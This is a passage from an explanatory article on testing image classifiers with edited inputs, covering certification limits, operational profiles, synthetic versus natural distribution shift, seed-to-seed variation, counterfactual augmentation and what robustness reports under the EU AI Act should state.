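This is above one half only if $p$ is above 0.944. With ten concepts, about 65% of the copies have at least one flip and many have several, so few classifiers will have a $p$ that high on a difficult task.

Of 400 generated bird images with ten concepts, Zhang, Hu and colleagues could certify only four to seven (1.00% to 1.75%) against a single flip. They got similar results for an ordinary ResNet and for PixPNet, which is designed to be interpretable and bases its answers on parts of the image. On an easier dataset with ten broad classes, the average certificate covered between one and about three flips.

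The low figure for birds doesn't mean that a single flip causes an error on 98% of the images. In a related test with 15 concepts, one random flip changed the ResNet's answer 42.7% of the time, so at least about 43% of those images have a flip that changes it. The true share could be anywhere above that.

Testing every combination of concept edits would show whether any of them makes the original, unsmoothed classifier fail. Ten concepts allow only ten single flips and 1,024 combinations in all, so this would take about as many images as the 1,000 random copies the study normally uses for each certificate. Smoothing is more useful when there are too many concepts to test every combination.

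"Accuracy" here also measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same, not whether it is right, because the reference label is the class that both classifiers predicted for the unedited image. Bird species differ in the features these concepts describe. If flipping a concept turns one species into another, a classifier that changes its answer may be correct, and a certificate that it won't change would prove excessive invariance.

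### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the edit that the researchers modelled, within the range they stated. If Semantify-NN certifies a photograph for rotations of up to 10 degrees, the proof doesn't cover a rotation of 11 degrees, or one of 5 degrees combined with some blur. It also applies only to that photograph, so an average certified rotation of 46 degrees over 200 images guarantees nothing about an image outside the sample.

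The proof also covers a calculated rotation, in which a formula blends neighbouring pixels and extends the picture's edges to fill the corners, whereas a tilted camera would record real scenery there. For the concept certificates, the edited images all come from one generator, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that real photographs may give different results. Their guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that deploys the original can't rely on it.

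Someone still has to check that the correct class stays the same across the whole range. A handwritten 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9, so a valid certificate that the classifier answers "6" at every angle would prove that it gets the upside-down digit wrong.

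## What edit tests can and cannot show about reliability

A certificate of robustness to every rotation of up to 10 degrees is valuable to a company whose cameras get knocked about but nearly worthless to one whose cameras are bolted to a wall, even if both use the same classifier. Its value depends on how often rotated images arrive, which no test of the classifier can measure.

Reliability is the failure rate under the conditions of use, meaning the probability that the classifier gets the next real input wrong. (Not everyone uses the word this way. Scher and Trügler point to a draft from NIST, the American standards institute, that uses it for sensitivity to small changes in the input.)

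### How often each condition occurs

An operational profile is a list of the conditions that a system will meet, with the share of inputs that arrive under each. If condition $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ and the classifier fails on a fraction $p_k$ of the inputs under it, the overall failure rate is

$$R = \sum_k \pi_k\,p_k .$$

The shares $\pi_k$ must add up to 1, so ordinary inputs need their own category, as do images that are both dark and blurred. An edit test can estimate the $p_k$, but the $\pi_k$ must come from another source, such as service logs or a random sample of incoming images that someone sorts by condition.

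Suppose a model fails on 40% of images under edit A, which occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and on 5% under edit B, which occurs in 1 case in 5.

| Condition | Share of images | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.1% | 40% | 40 |
| Edit B | 20% | 5% | 1,000 |

A's failure rate in the test is eight times B's, but B causes 25 times as many failures. Lowering the failure rate under B from 5% to 4.8% would prevent as many failures as eliminating all failures under A. A should still take priority if a failure under A does more than 25 times as much harm as a failure under B.

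Choosing a model by its plain average failure rate over edits can also lead to the wrong choice. A second model that fails on 10% of images under A and 8% under B has an average failure rate of 9%, compared with 22.5% for the first. But in use, these two edits would cause the second model to fail on 1,610 of every 100,000 images, compared with 1,040 for the first.

The frequency of a rare condition is hard to estimate. A random sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no case of A. But a rough estimate is often enough. If A were three times as common as assumed, it would cause only 120 failures per 100,000, and fixing B would still be the priority.

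The conditions in a profile also have to be narrow enough to separate cases where accuracy differs. In the bowel-tissue experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-18 classified 62.84% of images correctly when they changed the brightness in one direction and 76.83% when they changed it in the other. A single entry for "brightness" would hide this 14-point difference. Profiles go out of date too, and Scher and Trügler warn that the perturbations that occur in practice may differ from the ones a system's testers modelled.

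The calculation applies only to accidents and ordinary variation, because an attacker who learns that A often causes errors will make it far more common than 1 case in 1,000.

### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

Putting a test result into the formula assumes that blur made by a program harms the classifier about as much as blur made by a lens. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of assumption on 204 ImageNet classifiers, which are now old, under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, as well as style changes and norm-bounded attacks. The natural ones used unmodified pictures, either new photographs of the same classes or neighbouring frames of a video.

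More accurate models tend to do better on everything, and Taori and colleagues wanted to separate that from robustness. In their example, one model drops from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another drops from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust because it loses less. (A user who will face the new images should still prefer the second.) Their measure, effective robustness, is

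$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are a model's accuracies on the standard and new images, and $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new images that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Suppose that ordinary models with 76% on the standard test reach 64% on the new one. A specially trained model with 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of two points.

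Standard accuracy almost perfectly predicted the accuracy of ordinary models on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Effective robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore predicted it slightly better than robustness to norm-bounded noise, but accounted for only about 6% of the variation between models.

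However, there was little variation to explain. Nearly every model lay close to the line, and the notable exceptions among accurate models, all trained on far more data, were only one or two points above it. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the robustness methods of the time did not improve accuracy on new photographs than that artificial tests rank models wrongly. Extra data didn't help much either, at best reducing the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

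The same study contains exceptions. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, a model trained with two kinds of artificial edits had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. An adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than its normally trained counterpart. This is consistent with the idea that norm-bounded training makes a network rely less on fine texture, which would help with renditions because a painted dog has the texture of paint, not fur.

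On two sets of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, meaning they were that much more accurate than their standard accuracy would predict. But adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still less accurate on the frames than ResNet-50 without this training, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

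More recent evidence appears more favorable to artificial tests. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) studied segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It compared the models' scores under 15 artificial corruptions with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. The average scores had a correlation of 0.759, and the paper concludes that the artificial tests are a reliable proxy.

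Single conditions varied much more:

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures brighter.

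The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so a model that is better overall scores higher on both tests, whereas Taori and colleagues first removed the part of each score that standard accuracy predicts. A buyer who only wants the better of two models can use the raw correlation, but it doesn't support the claim that training on artificial fog will help in real fog, or that a 5% failure rate in one means 5% in the other.

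The gap between artificial and natural tests persists in large pretrained models. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 comparison that includes image-and-text models such as CLIP, found that they did well on controlled datasets but were often of limited use on real-world ones.

Artificial edits seem to be more useful for finding which images are fragile. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that earlier researchers had rephotographed from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper prints under 162. They gave 44 classifiers artificially corrupted versions of the originals. For each classifier, they took the pictures it had classified correctly and ranked them by the average probability it gave the right class under corruption.

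Under mild conditions, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest by corruption score contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence in the original instead, the riskiest 20% contained 58% and 36%. A random 20% would contain about 20%. The ranking got worse when Wei and colleagues swapped corruption scores between pictures of the same class, so the scores contain information about the individual picture, not just its class.

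Testing only the riskiest pictures is a good way to use a small budget for physical tests, but not to estimate reliability. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pictures would fail when shown on a screen. The riskiest 200 contain about 67 of them, so about 33.5% of the tested pictures fail, more than three times the true rate of 10%. A tester who also wants to estimate the overall failure rate needs a separate random sample.

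### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Choosing between two models takes less information than predicting how often either will fail. Edit tests can help with that choice even without a profile of how often each kind of input occurs in use, because models with the same accuracy on unedited inputs may behave quite differently on edited ones.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same images with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four corruptions are at their highest severity.

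| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, new photographs | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Two randomly chosen ResNet-50 copies would typically differ in accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and by nearly 3 points on pixelated ones. Chance errors can't explain the larger difference, because with 50,000 test images their standard deviation would be only about 0.2 points.

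D'Amour and colleagues call the training process underspecified because the data and the ordinary test score do not determine which of many equally good solutions training will reach. A network can classify the same photographs correctly by relying on different clues. Pixelation destroys some of these clues, and the ordinary score does not favour the ones that survive.

They found the same thing with language models, this time using a true edit test. They made 100 versions of BERT, an older language model, to score how similar two sentences are. The edit changes "a woman is walking" to "a man is walking", and the model compares each with "a doctor is walking". All the versions agreed closely with human ratings on the ordinary test, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender leaning for each profession and the real share of women in that profession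 ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions had learned the stereotype much more strongly than others, and no one could have told which from the ordinary scores.

Ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease also differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but according to a statistical test, a difference this large had a 0.7% probability of arising by chance. A similar experiment with skin conditions was less clear, because sampling noise could explain the variation between networks for most skin types.

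A developer can train several copies of a classifier and keep the one that does best under the edits that matter. This need not reduce ordinary accuracy. The choice of edits is important, though. D'Amour and colleagues found only weak correlations between a copy's scores on different corruptions, so the best copy on pixelated images may be mediocre under motion blur.

The result also means that when a comparison of training methods uses only one trained network per method, a three-point lead on pixelated images may come from the random seed rather than the method. An edit test also applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a company that retrains its model every month has to repeat the test every month, even if the code and ordinary accuracy haven't changed.

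Tests of this sort have since spread to medical imaging, clinical prediction and language tasks, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer models. The study uses clinicians' experience to restrict what a model may learn, which addresses the problem during training rather than after a test reveals it.

### Whether repairs improve more than the score

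An engineer who finds a failing edit will usually add examples of it to the training data and test again. The score nearly always goes up. In the earlier example, suppose that retraining lowers the failure rate under edit A from 40% to zero but raises the rate on images with neither edit by 0.1 percentage points. Per 100,000 images, this prevents 40 failures but causes about 80 new ones among the roughly 79,900 images with neither edit, so the system is less reliable overall.

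The most direct evidence about such repairs comes from research on text. Counterfactual augmentation adds label-changing edits, like those in contrast sets, to the training data. Researchers hope the classifier will learn which words matter, since the rest of the text stays the same.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) tested whether training on edited examples helps models decide if one sentence follows from another. Adding edited examples improved performance on text from other sources, but adding a similar number of ordinary examples improved it just as much, so the gain cannot be attributed to the edits. The edited examples also sometimes made models less robust to examples designed to be difficult.

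A classifier trained on edited examples can learn the edit instead of the task. If most edits turn praise into criticism by inserting "not", the word strongly predicts the negative label in the training set, and the classifier may then label "not bad at all" as negative. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) supports the idea that variety is what matters, since models trained on more types of edit did better on unfamiliar text when the amount of data was held fixed. Edited examples beat ordinary ones only when there were fewer than about 2,000 of them, probably because larger ordinary datasets contain much of the variety that the edits supply.

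Later studies are more encouraging. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) let a program rewrite sentences more freely, while keeping them fairly close to the originals, and these edits improved sentiment classification on unfamiliar text more than minimal edits did. *Macro* (2026) generates counterfactuals in several languages. Its examples raised accuracy on two datasets, while those from another generator lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. It measured accuracy on the original test sets, so these results are evidence only about ordinary inputs.

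Repairing a model's failures on an edit can improve its reliability, but a higher score on that edit is hardly evidence that reliability has improved. A fair check compares the repaired model with one trained on the same amount of new, ordinary data. It tests both models on ordinary inputs, on edits that neither saw in training and, if possible, on new inputs from deployment.

### Consistency across close variants

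A system's average score can make it look steadier than it is for someone who relies on it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* for large language models, including ones that accept images. These are general models that answer in words, not classifiers with a fixed list of classes. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants.

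The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on all four attempts. Across the 18 models, the share of families solved at least sometimes exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

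The average of 85.8% is high for models with these single-try scores. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of the time. The errors must therefore cluster in certain families, which should make them easier to find and avoid.

The scores do not measure how often models fail in use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. The exam also becomes outdated quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on it over six months and invites people to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

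The scoring method would suit ordinary edit tests too. A tester could group each photograph with three label-preserving edits and count a group as correct only if the classifier gets all four images right. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 97% of the images. If the first makes scattered errors, it gets about 89% of the groups right, but if the other fails on all four versions of the same few photographs, it gets 97%. The tester could then tell a classifier that has trouble with edits from one that has trouble with particular photographs.

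### Errors and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes a distinction similar to the one between failure rates and adversarial search. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It applies only to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that may arise in the system or its surroundings, including through its interaction with people. It gives backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by outsiders to exploit a system's weaknesses. Developers must, where appropriate, address attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

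The same edit can fall under either paragraph. Blur from a dirty lens is an error in the surroundings, but blur that someone adds to a photograph to defeat a face-recognition system is an attack. A failure rate weighted by an operational profile is suitable evidence about the lens. A low average failure rate doesn't show that the system can resist the attack, so the developer needs an adversarial search. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but it doesn't prescribe norm balls, structured edits or any particular score.

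As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until technical standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. The 2024 dates may no longer apply, so a developer would need to check the Act as amended.

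### What a report of an edit test should state

D'Amour and colleagues use "contract" to mean an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test can prove wrong. A contract might state that the model's accuracy on slides from a particular laboratory falls by no more than two points when the focus is off by up to five micrometres, whereas "the model is robust to blur" is too vague to be one. If a test disproved the specific statement, a reader would know what that meant for the laboratory.

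Accuracy before and after an edit is not enough to show how stable a classifier is. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right before an edit and 880 after it. The edit may have made 20 correct answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it may have made 100 wrong and corrected 80, in which case the classifier is far less stable. Wei and colleagues therefore sort each pair of original and edited images by whether the answer stays right, goes wrong, becomes right, stays wrong in the same way or changes to a different wrong answer.

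A change in confidence can matter even when the answer stays the same. If a system refers every case below 80% confidence to a person, an edit that lowers confidence from 90% to 60% creates extra work even if the classifier's answer is still right. The five counts don't include this, so a report on such a system should also give the number of correct answers that fell below the threshold and the number of wrong answers that stayed above it.

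A reader who has to decide whether to trust the classifier also needs to know:

- which edits the tester used, over what range and in what combinations, and why anyone should expect them in service;
- who checked that the correct class stayed the same, on how many edited inputs, and how many they rejected;
- whether the tester drew the edits at random or searched for failures, and how hard the search was;
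- how many independent originals there were, whether the tester picked them at random or for looking risky, and the margin of error;
- the failure rate for each edit separately, next to the rate on unedited inputs;
- how many copies of the model the developer trained, how much their scores varied, and which copy will go into service;
- which of the edits, or close relatives of them, were in the training data;
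- the operational profile behind any overall failure rate, including where its shares came from and when someone last checked them.

Without a profile, the report can still compare models edit by edit and describe the failures observed, but it should leave the overall failure rate blank.
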